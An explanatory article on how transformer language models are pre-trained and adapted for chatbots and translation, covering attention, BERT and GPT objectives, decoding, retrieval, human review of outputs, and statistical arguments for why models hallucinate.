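# Transformer language models in chatbots and translation: how reliable their outputs are and what human checking catches

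## How transformer language models are pre-trained

A transformer language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large models of this type, and so do many translation systems. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a machine translation system. A year later, a Google team released BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), the best-known early language model built on the design.

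In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a transformer language model learns to predict missing or next words in billions of words of text. The text it later produces usually reads well, even when it is false or does not match the document it should translate or summarise. Anyone who relies on that text therefore needs to know how often it is wrong and how many of the errors a human checker would catch, and both depend partly on pre-training.

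### From text to vectors

A neural network works on numbers, so text must first be converted into them. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. BERT's tokenizer, for example, has a vocabulary of 30,000 entries and splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less". These pieces let a fixed vocabulary cover almost any word, including names and misspellings.

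The model stores a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token, and the smaller version of BERT uses 768. These numbers start out random. Training adjusts them, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

Token vectors carry no information about order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the network the same three inputs. Vaswani and colleagues solved this by adding a second vector to each token's vector, based only on the token's position in the text. They computed these position vectors from sine and cosine waves, and got nearly identical results when they let the model learn them instead.

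### Attention, with small numbers

At this point the vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, apart from its position. Attention is the operation that brings in the context. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of numbers and so obtains three new vectors for it: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, and the closeness of each match decides how much of that token's value goes into the result. In matrix form, with one row per token:

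$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector. Softmax turns a list of scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into positive weights that add up to 1 by replacing each $z_i$ with $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

Take the sentence "the bank flooded" and compute the new vector for "bank". All the numbers are invented. Let the query of "bank" be (2, 0, 1, 0), so that $d_k=4$ and $\sqrt{d_k}=2$. To make the result readable, let the first number of each value stand for money and the second for water. (The numbers in a real model rarely have such tidy meanings.)

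| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |
| flooded | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 4) |

The third column multiplies query and key number by number and adds up the products. For "flooded" that is 2×2 + 0×0 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 4. The weights come from $e^0=1$, $e^1\approx2.72$ and $e^2\approx7.39$, each divided by their sum, 11.11. The result for "bank" is the weighted sum of the values:

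$$0.090\,(0,0)+0.245\,(2,2)+0.665\,(0,4)\approx(0.49,\ 3.15)$$

The value vector for "bank" is split evenly between money and water. After one step of attention, the resulting vector represents mostly water, because "flooded" received two thirds of the attention weight.

The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from becoming too large. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more components give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make softmax put nearly all the weight on a single token, which leaves only a tiny signal for training to use to improve the model. Without the division, the weight on "flooded" in the example would rise from 0.665 to 0.867.

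A real transformer runs several such calculations in parallel, each with its own learned tables. The original had eight of these "attention heads". A small network then processes each position separately and passes the result to the next layer, which repeats these steps. Earlier translation networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the positions of a training text at once. This suits the parallel chips used for training, and the larger of the two original models trained in 3.5 days on eight of them.

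### Encoders and decoders

The original transformer had two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and every position can use information from every other, as in the example above. The decoder generates the translation one token at a time. Later words don't exist yet when it generates a token, so during training the model blocks each position from using later ones by setting their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

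In "the bank flooded", blocking "flooded" changes the weights for "bank" to 0.269 on "the" and 0.731 on itself. The resulting vector for "bank" is (1.46, 1.46), which is still ambiguous because it is evenly split between money and water. The vector for "flooded" can combine the two words, because "flooded" comes after "bank".

### How BERT learns

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) kept only the transformer's encoder and trained it to fill in blanks. They used BooksCorpus, a collection of books with 800 million words, and 2,500 million words from English Wikipedia, leaving out lists, tables and headers. Nobody had to label the data, because the answers were already in the text.

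Each training example starts with two stretches of text, together at most 512 tokens long. In half of the examples the second stretch follows the first in the corpus, and in the other half it comes from a random place in the corpus. The training software then selects 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. It replaces a selected token with a mask symbol in 80% of cases and with a random token in 10%, and leaves it unchanged in the remaining 10%. In the paper's example, "hairy" is the selected token in "my dog is hairy", and the model has to predict it whether the input is "my dog is" followed by the mask symbol, "my dog is apple", or the original sentence.

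The mixed rule is used because the mask symbol never occurs after pre-training. A model trained only on masks might produce useful vectors at masked positions and poor ones elsewhere. Under the mixed rule, nothing in the input marks which words are genuine, so the model has to maintain a good vector for every token. Random substitution affects only 1.5% of all tokens, too few to do visible harm. The rule made little difference in testing, however. Using the mask symbol every time gave 84.3% accuracy on a test of whether one sentence implies another, against 84.2% with the mixed rule. When the vectors were frozen and used to find names in text, the mixed rule did better, scoring 94.9 against 94.0.

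BERT's second pre-training task is next-sentence prediction. The model uses the vector of a marker at the start of the input to predict whether the second stretch of text followed the first in the original text. It reached 97 to 98% accuracy. Leaving this task out lowered BERT's score by 3.5 points on a test of matching questions to sentences that answer them, but barely changed its score on judging film reviews.

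BERT came in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers, 12 attention heads and 110 million parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. BERT-large has 24 layers, 16 attention heads and 340 million parameters. Each took four days to pre-train, with about 40 passes through the corpus.

Later work has revised parts of the recipe, including the 15% masking rate. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) trained encoders on trillions of tokens, until more text no longer improved their test results, and then compared masking rates. Lower rates gave better classification, and a rate of 50% gave the best document retrieval. These results suggest that 15% is a compromise between the two uses. Several earlier studies had recommended rates above 15%, especially for larger models, but they had trained on far less text, where a high rate helps because the model learns faster.

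### The loss for one masked word

Training needs a number that measures how bad a prediction was. Take the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", mask the first word, and assume that each city name is a single token. BERT computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary at the masked position. Suppose it gives 0.60 to "Canberra", 0.25 to "Sydney", 0.10 to "Melbourne" and 0.05 to everything else together. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that stood in the text:

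$$L=-\ln 0.60\approx 0.51$$

The loss would have been 0.05 at a probability of 0.95 and 4.61 at 0.01, so it rises sharply when the model gives the right answer a very low probability. BERT adds a second loss of the same form for next-sentence prediction. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.90 on that task, this would add $-\ln 0.90\approx0.11$, for a total of 0.62. The training software then calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes all those changes together. BERT was trained for a million such steps, with 256 pieces of text in each.

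### Next-token prediction and encoder-decoder models

The GPT models from OpenAI use the decoder half and learn a simpler task, which is to predict each token from the ones before it. Multiplying these predictions together gives a probability for a whole text:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Given the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a left-to-right model predicts "Canberra" with no preceding text, then "is" from "Canberra", and finally "Australia" from "Canberra is the capital of". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, as in masked training, but it is calculated for every token instead of 15% of them. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a special case of masking in which the mask covers everything to the right of the text seen so far.

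Using only the preceding words as context can lower a model's performance. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT-base and compared it with a two-sided version trained on the same data, both without next-sentence prediction. On a test of finding answers in a passage, the two-sided model scored 87.9 and the left-to-right model scored 77.8.

A left-to-right model can write text because it is pre-trained to predict the next token. It produces probabilities for that token, software picks one and appends it to the text, and the longer text becomes the next input. BERT has no equivalent process, since it makes one prediction for each position in an existing text. A programmer can extend a sentence with BERT by repeatedly adding a mask at the end and letting the model fill it, but BERT's training included almost no examples of continuing a text with nothing to the right. *Exploring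 the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) likewise describes encoder-only models as suited to classification and picking out a passage of text, but not to translation or summarising.

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) tested whether extra training could turn an encoder into a decoder, or a decoder into an encoder. It trained pairs of encoders and decoders that differed only in attention pattern and prediction task, using the same data, and then trained each model on the other's task for a further 50 billion tokens. The converted models still did worse than those trained for the task from the start. An encoder with 400 million parameters beat a converted decoder with a billion on sentence classification, and decoders likewise beat converted encoders at generating text. However, the extra training was small compared with the original 2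 trillion tokens, and the difference may be easier to overcome than this result implies. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that next-token training followed by masked training makes a better encoder than masked training alone.

Encoder-decoder models keep both halves. The 2019 paper's model, T5, learned from text with gaps in it. Given "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the software removes "for inviting" and "last" and leaves a numbered placeholder in each gap. The encoder processes what remains, and the decoder writes out the missing pieces in order. At each step the decoder matches its queries against the encoder's keys and values, so it can use the entire input as well as its own output so far. This suits translation, where the encoder takes the source sentence and the decoder produces the translation. Most newer models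 use only one half, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A decoder-only model can also translate if the source sentence comes first in its input.

### What the training objective rewards

All of these models earn a low loss in the same way, by giving high probability to the text that occurred. Nothing in the formula refers to the world the text describes. Suppose that of 100 sentences in the training data beginning "The capital of Australia is", 90 continue with "Canberra" and 10, written by people who were mistaken, with "Sydney". Suppose also that nothing else in the context distinguishes them. A model that gives probability $q$ to "Canberra" and $1-q$ to "Sydney" has an average loss of

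$$L(q)=-0.9\ln q-0.1\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q=0.9$, where it is about 0.33. A model with $q=0.99$ would state the truth more reliably, but its loss is about 0.47. Training would push $q$ back towards 0.9, where the model repeats the mistake as often as people make it.

Language models learn facts by learning to predict text. Most sentences about Australia's capital are correct, so a model cannot predict them well without storing the correct answer in its parameters. It can also learn from context that an encyclopedia entry and a joke continue differently. Accuracy is a by-product of this training, and it is highest where many writers agree and lowest where the data are thin or the writers are wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a certain rate of error from the training objective itself.

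The training objective also "weights every token equally", which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, lists among the model's limitations. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.60, the loss for that token is 0.51 whether it is "the" or the number of milligrams in a prescription, even though an error in the dose matters far more to a patient.

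The formula also leaves out faithfulness to a source. When the GPT-3 team asked the model to correct the grammar of "Mary arranged for, in St. Louis, John to rent a house cheap," it answered "Mary arranged for John to rent a house in St. Louis." The new sentence reads better but leaves out that the house was cheap. This is a single example from a short list of corrections, so it doesn't show how often such losses occur. But errors of this kind are hard for checkers to catch, because someone who saw only the output would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

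Training on pairs of source sentences and human translations helps, because the model can hardly predict the translation without using the source. But the loss still compares the model's predicted tokens with those of one existing translation, rather than comparing meanings.

### From BERT's results to the models of 2026

BERT's results in 2018 were a large improvement over earlier models. On GLUE, a collection of English sentence-classification tests, BERT-large scored 80.5, against 72.8 for the first GPT. SQuAD 1.1 consists of questions about Wikipedia passages that contain the answers, and responses are scored by their overlap with answers that people marked. A combination of seven BERT models scored 93.2 on this test, above the human score of 91.2. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage doesn't answer, which a model should leave unanswered. BERT scored 83.1 on SQuAD 2.0, below the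 human score of 89.5.

These figures are out of date, and they measure something narrower than a chatbot's reliability. BERT chose labels or marked a span of an existing passage, so it could not invent a sentence. Newer encoders have since outscored it on the same kinds of tasks. When Weller and colleagues fine-tuned and tested several encoders on GLUE in the same way, BERT-large scored 85.2 and their own encoder of similar size scored 90.8.

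The leading models in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, as ranked in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). BERT-type encoders still do much of the high-volume work around such models that needs little compute. Park and colleagues give the examples of finding documents for a chatbot to draw on, filtering training data and scoring answers during later training. BERT-base alone had 90 million downloads in March 2025.

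### Errors and human checking: the basic terms

*Hallucination* is fluent output that is false about the world or unfaithful to its source text. A chatbot that names Sydney as the capital of Australia makes the first kind of error. A translation that turns "take with food" into "take twice a day with food" makes the second, even if twice a day is the right dose.

*Inherited bias* is a systematic skew in a model's output that the model learned from patterns in its training data. For example, Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". A translation system shows inherited bias if it regularly translates "o" as "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses.

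*Human-in-the-loop checking* means that a person reviews the model's output, and can correct or reject it, before anyone uses it. For example, a hospital translator might compare machine-translated discharge instructions with the original before the patient receives them.

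## From a pre-trained model to a chatbot or a translator

A pre-trained model can fill gaps in a text or continue it, but it doesn't reliably answer a customer or translate a letter. Developers adapt it to these tasks with further training and with software around the model. Their choices affect how often the output is wrong and what kind of mistake a reader or checker has to look for.

### One customer question, two kinds of chatbot

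*Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) presents Banking77, a collection of 13,083 customer-service questions sorted under 77 intents, or purposes of a request. One bank customer's question, "I thought my topup was all done but now the money is gone", has the intent "reverted top-up", meaning that a payment into the account went through and was then reversed. A similar intent, "failed top-up", covers payments that never went through.

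In a prepared-reply chatbot, staff write one reply for each intent, and a BERT-type encoder chooses among the replies. The encoder turns the question into vectors. A small added layer converts the start marker's vector into a score for each intent, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Developers fine-tune the encoder and the added layer together on labelled questions, using the same negative-logarithm loss as in pre-training.

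Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.55 to "failed top-up", 0.37 to "reverted top-up" and 0.08 to everything else. The software then sends the reply for failed top-ups, perhaps "Your card issuer declined the payment, so no money has left your card." Staff approved that reply, and it would be true for another customer, but it is false for this one. Developers can set a threshold, say 0.60, below which the bot asks the customer to rephrase or calls in an employee. A higher threshold means fewer wrong replies but more questions the bot doesn't answer.

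BERT-large chose the right intent for 93.7% of Banking77's test questions after fine-tuning on the full training set, and for 83.4% after fine-tuning on only ten examples per intent. Casanueva and colleagues consider such small sets typical of a new commercial system. Questions from a live service can be harder. In *Intent Classification for Bank Chatbots through LLM Fine-Tuning*, Lajčinová, Valábek and Spišiak (2024) tested a Slovak version of BERT on about 300 real queries to a chatbot with prepared replies, and it classified 77.2% correctly. They counted an answer as correct only if the classifier's confidence passed a threshold, so some of the remaining 22.8% were refusals rather than wrong replies.

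An LLM can do the selecting too. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of intents and no training examples. They compared it with RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, which they fine-tuned on thousands of labelled questions. On a test with 150 intents, the two scored almost the same, 88.5% for Claude and 89.1% for RoBERTa, but they made different errors. The test includes 1,000 questions that fit none of the intents. Claude recognised 85.6% of these, while RoBERTa recognised 58.1% and assigned the rest an intent. On questions that did fit an intent, RoBERTa was right 96.0% of the time and Claude 89.2%. RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds per question and Claude about a second.

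Developers can combine a fast classifier with an LLM. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) summarises an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which the classifier answered questions when its confidence was high and passed the rest to the LLM. This took half as long as using the LLM for everything, and accuracy was about 2% lower.

In a generative chatbot, the LLM writes the reply itself. It might answer the same customer, "Your top-up was reversed because a security check timed out. The money will be back on your card within three working days." This reply gets the intent right, but if the model had no access to the customer's account or the bank's rules, it made up both the security check and the three days. No employee has had a chance to check or correct these sentences. A generative bot can also misread the question, as a classifier can.

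A chatbot can generate its reply directly or identify the user's intent first. Bolshinsky, Kupiec and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?*, compared the two designs on two sets of customer-service exchanges. They report that direct generation coped surprisingly well with ambiguous and incomplete requests, while the intent-first design was easier to control and interpret. When an intent-first system misidentifies the intent, its reply is usually wrong too.

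Bank of America's customer assistant, Erica, still uses only prepared replies. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* describes a system with more than 700 intents, no LLM and two million interactions a day. Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's chief technology and information officer, argued that a model that hallucinates even 2% of the time is wrong too often for a bank. His argument leaves out errors in selecting a prepared reply, which also misinform customers. Fine-tuned BERT chose the wrong intent for 6.3% of the Banking77 questions, about three times that 2% rate. Erica has some protection against such errors, because customers who type a question can pick from a list of common ones, and they confirm the details of a payment before it goes through.

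LLM systems can also use intent classification to choose which model or tool will handle a request, as *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) explains. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a Malaysian bank's classifier, which was fine-tuned on about 100,000 examples of the informal and mixed language that customers use. It sends "pay people I owe" to a program that handles transfers. A wrong choice in such a system could start the wrong operation as well as produce the wrong text.

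### Instruction tuning and preference training

A model that has only been pre-trained would make a poor generative chatbot. Given the top-up question alone, it might continue with another customer's complaint, because web pages often list such questions one after another. Developers address this with instruction tuning, in which they collect requests paired with good responses, many written by people, and fine-tune the model to predict each response from its request. The loss is the same next-token loss used in pre-training, usually applied only to the response tokens.

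After fine-tuning, the model answers a question instead of continuing the page, but its answers can still be false. If a response in the fine-tuning set contains a fact the model didn't learn in pre-training, training still rewards the model for stating it. Enough such examples may teach it to give a definite answer whether or not it has the information. Examples whose correct response is "I don't have access to your account" teach it to decline to answer.

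Instruction tuning needs a finished response to imitate, and people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a perfect one. Preference training uses such comparisons. OpenAI used the method for the predecessors of ChatGPT and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The instruction-tuned model produces several responses to a request, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r$ that agrees with the rankings. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, its loss is

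$$L=-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the fraction is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice people made. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31.

The developers then let the chatbot answer many new requests and adjust its parameters so that its responses score higher. They subtract a penalty when it moves too far from the instruction-tuned model:

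$$\text{objective}=r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the response, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could start producing odd texts that score well because the reward model was not trained on anything like them.

People found the answers much more useful after preference training. OpenAI's raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. How preference training affects truthfulness depends on what the raters can check. A rater who has no access to the customer's account may well prefer the reply with the three-day deadline, because it sounds more helpful than one that admits the cause is unknown. The reward model will then give high scores to confident detail. Raters with time and reference material can counter this by marking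 down claims they cannot confirm.

The gains in truthfulness are also hard to measure. In the paper's acknowledgements, the OpenAI team thanked Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin for pointing out that an automatic truthfulness score had overstated the gains.

For mathematics and programming, developers can check answers automatically instead of relying on raters' opinions. An answer about a top-up can be checked this way only if someone connects the system to the bank's records.

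### Documents and web search

Retrieval gives the model text to work from when it answers. In a typical system, software cuts the bank's help pages into passages, and an encoder turns each passage into a vector and stores it. When a question comes in, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the software picks the passages whose vectors are closest. A slower model, the re-ranker, can then compare the question with each of these passages and put the best ones first. *Bringing the State-of-the-Art to Customers* (2023) describes a customer-support system with a retriever and a re-ranker behind a BERT intent classifier. In a chatbot, the software adds the top passages to the LLM's input, with an instruction to answer from them.

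If the bank's page on reverted top-ups gives a period of ten working days, a model with retrieval can copy that figure instead of inventing one. This works even if the bank changed its rules after pre-training ended. But the retriever may return the page on failed top-ups, and the LLM may then summarise that page accurately but still misinform the customer, much as a prepared-reply bot does. The page may also be out of date. Even with the right page, the model may add an unsupported detail or omit an exception. Someone who checks the reply therefore has to confirm both that the passage is the right one and that the reply follows it.

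Web search extends retrieval to pages that the chatbot's operator did not choose. The model writes a search query, a search engine returns pages, and software puts parts of them into the model's input. The answer can then cover recent events and include links. It can also repeat a page's errors or link to a page that doesn't support the claim. Benchmark tests, covered later, measure how much web search lowers error rates.

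### Translation, from paired sentences to prompts

Google Translate launched in 2006 using statistics on how often words and short phrases occur, and switched to neural networks in 2016, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer in 2017, a year after the switch.

"Attention Is All You Need" describes a Transformer trained on sentences paired with human translations, about 4.5 million pairs for English and German and 36 million for English and French. During training, the decoder predicts each token from the human translator's preceding tokens. When the trained model translates, it predicts from its own preceding tokens, so it has to continue from any mistakes it has made, which it never had to do in training.

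Paired sentences are scarce for most languages, but ordinary text is more plentiful, so developers began to use pre-trained models in translation. They can start a translation system's encoder from the parameters of a BERT-type model, or feed such a model's vectors into the translator as extra input. mBART, which Facebook released in 2020, pre-trains the decoder as well. It learns to restore damaged text in 25 languages before developers fine-tune it on translations. This helps most when there are few paired sentences. However, the pre-trained decoder also strongly favors sentences that are typical of the target language, and with little paired data to tie its output to the source, it can produce a natural sentence with a different meaning.

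Multilingual models share one set of parameters among many languages, and a marker in the input sets the output language. Meta's NLLB-200, from 2022, covers about 200 languages. Training on a language with a lot of text can help the model with a related low-resource language. The model can also translate between two languages even if its training data had no translations between them. This matters for a service like Google Translate, whose almost 250 languages make more than 60,000 combinations of source and target language. But a multilingual model sometimes produces the wrong language, and the languages compete for its capacity.

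The older solution for rare language pairs was to translate through English, which loses distinctions that English doesn't make. When French is translated into German this way, "tu" and "vous" both become "you", so the choice between the familiar and the formal form in German becomes a guess.

A general LLM can translate with only a prompt such as "Translate this letter into German for a patient". Its pre-training data includes many languages and some translations, and later training may add more. A user can supply a glossary, describe the reader or include the whole document, so that a name or technical term stays the same throughout. Google now uses its Gemini models in Translate, and Yao says they have improved how it handles idioms and slang.

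Because a general LLM is flexible, it makes errors that are less typical of a dedicated translation system. It may shorten a text, add an explanation, or answer a question in the source instead of translating it. It can also make ordinary translation errors in very natural language. In *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), the medical translator Carol Bereuter describes finding an AI translation that had turned "micro" into "milli", an error that makes a dose a thousand times too high. She said such errors are now much harder to spot because the text flows so well.

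### How software picks the words

Decoding is the step in which software picks the next token from the model's probabilities. Take the French sentence "L'avocat est mûr", which means "The avocado is ripe". "Avocat" can also mean "lawyer", and "mûr" can mean "mature". Assume that each English word is one token and that "The" and "is" are certain. The other probabilities are invented:

| Translation | Probability of the noun | Probability of the last word | Product |
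|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer is mature | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.260 |
| The lawyer is ripe | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.156 |
| The avocado is ripe | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.432 |
| The avocado is mature | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.048 |

(After "The lawyer is", the remaining 0.20 goes to other words.)

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and cannot go back. Here it wrongly picks "lawyer", by 0.52 to 0.48. After "lawyer", "mature" is more probable than "ripe", so the output is "The lawyer is mature". "The lawyer is ripe" would have looked suspicious, but this sentence makes sense, so a reader who doesn't know French would see nothing odd.

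Beam search keeps several unfinished translations at once. With a beam of two, it keeps both "The lawyer" and "The avocado", extends each, and compares the products of their word probabilities. "The avocado is ripe" has the highest product, 0.432. Vaswani and colleagues used a beam of four. Beam search finds more probable sentences than greedy decoding, but the most probable sentence can still be wrong. If the model had given "avocado" a probability of 0.20 and "lawyer" 0.80, beam search would also have returned "The lawyer is mature", with a product of 0.40 against 0.18 for "The avocado is ripe".

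Beam search favors short translations. It scores a translation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so each further token lowers the score. Five tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give a score of 0.33, while ten give 0.11. A translation that drops a clause may therefore score higher than a complete one. Developers correct the scores for length to reduce this bias.

Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability. In the example it would produce "The avocado is ripe" 43% of the time and "The lawyer is mature" 26% of the time. Chatbots commonly use sampling, because it gives more varied text, and this is one reason why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls the variation by replacing each probability $p_i$ with

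$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token more likely. At $T=0.5$, the probability of "lawyer" rises from 0.52 to 0.54. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which picks "lawyer" every time. Low temperature makes output more consistent, even when it is wrong. François Yvon, a research director at the French research organisation CNRS, made the general point in Colliander's article that what is probably right is not the same as what is right.

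The same thing happens in a chatbot's reply. Once the bank's bot has written "Your top-up failed because", the likely next words give a reason for a failure, although the top-up had succeeded at first. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before the final answer and can correct such a start there. These steps take more time and computing power, and they can contain errors too.

### How many people use them, and who sees the output first

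Both uses had reached more than a billion people by 2026, by the companies' own counts. OpenAI wrote in a blog post on 31 July 2026, quoted by CTV News, that its models reached "more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses". Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that the company, at a press briefing on 2 December, put ChatGPT alone at about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February.

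Yao, a vice president at Google, wrote in April 2026 that more than a billion people ask Google for help with translation each month. They translate around a trillion words a month in Google Translate and the company's search and camera tools, or roughly a thousand words per person. Google had already given the trillion-word figure in August 2025, in Sheets's *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate*, so these rounded numbers are a poor measure of recent growth.

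Most of this output goes straight to the user. Nobody reviews a ChatGPT answer, or Google's translation of a menu through a phone's camera, before it appears on the screen. Google's live translation plays into the listener's headphones while the other person is still talking. Its users are often the people least able to check it, because they don't know the other language. For chatbots that use prepared replies, staff check the replies in advance, but nobody checks which one the software selects before the user sees it.

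Other uses put a person between the model and the client. Bank of America (2026) has added generative AI to EricaAssist, a tool for more than 18,000 customer-service employees. It summarises why a client is calling and recommends next steps in under three seconds, and the employee decides what to tell the client. The bank reports that the tool shortens calls by nearly a minute. But an employee on a call has little time to check a recommendation against the underlying documents. When American Banker visited, the bank's wealth-management arm was testing a slower process in which an AI model condenses long internal guides into short answers and a person reviews and approves the content.

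The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss nonprofit, has people revise AI translations of Wikipedia articles before publication. In a study of 119 articles, described by Colliander, the revisers changed 27% of the AI-generated text. Three quarters of the corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced, and 5 to 6% of the errors changed the meaning of the original. John Zimmerman, the association's founder, concluded that such articles need review before publication, but he thinks unreviewed AI translation is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists.

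## What theory says about why the models state falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-written by the OpenAI computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, argues on statistical grounds that a model that imitates its training text well will produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true. In May 2025, researchers asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn, according to the paper. A single mistaken web page is unlikely to explain three different wrong dates.

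### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) give a model the deliberately easy task of producing statements like the ones it learned from. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world never changes, and no prompt can mislead the model. If the model still produces falsehoods, bad data cannot be their only cause.

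Kalai and Vempala's argument concerns *arbitrary facts*, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of their examples is that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model can learn the rule that makes 572 < 120523 true, even if that inequality is missing from its training data, but it can't use a rule to work out what somebody had for lunch. The formal version assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true, and that false statements far outnumber true ones, as they do for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

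The model must also be *calibrated*, which here means that its probabilities match the text it learned from. More commonly, the word means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, the statements that the model produces with a probability of one in a million should, on average, each have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in new text from the same source. Pre-training pushes a model towards this kind of calibration, just as it pushed the probability of "Canberra" towards 90%, the share of sentences that contained it.

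The last step is to estimate how many facts the training data lack. Suppose the data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 200 are about people whose birthday is stated only once, and the other 800 are about better-known people whose birthdays are repeated. A statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being the only one about that person. By the same reasoning, the next birthday statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone who is absent from the data. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

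A calibrated model therefore has to devote about 20% of its birthday statements to people whose birthdays it never saw. It has no basis for choosing among the 365 dates, so it gets 364 out of 365 of these statements wrong. Its hallucination rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

The model may well have memorised all 200 birthdays that appear once. Their number matters only because it helps estimate how many other birthdays are missing from the data.

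In symbols, the bound is

$$h\ \ge\ f_1-\text{Mis}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\varepsilon}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

Here $h$ is the hallucination rate, the share of the model's statements that are false, and $f_1$ is the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Mis is the miscalibration, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. There are at most $e^{-s}$ true statements for every false one, $n$ is the number of training documents, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound means that the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear once, minus the miscalibration and two corrections. The corrections are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and there are many training documents.

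In the example, with 1,000 statements and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the last term alone is about 0.20, which cancels the 20% completely. The example shows where the 20% comes from, but a guarantee requires far more data.

Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody could prove a much higher bound. A program that repeats known facts 80% of the time and picks an unseen statement at random the other 20% is almost perfectly calibrated, and it hallucinates at most 20% of the time. (It would be a terrible language model.)

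### From writing statements to judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the argument to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". It compares writing a statement with an apparently easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the items in this "Is-It-Valid" test are valid statements, drawn as in the training data, and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge. Software labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The resulting inequality is

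$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The left side is the rate at which the model produces errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the rate at which it misclassifies items in the test. $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The miscalibration $\delta$ is the gap between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text.

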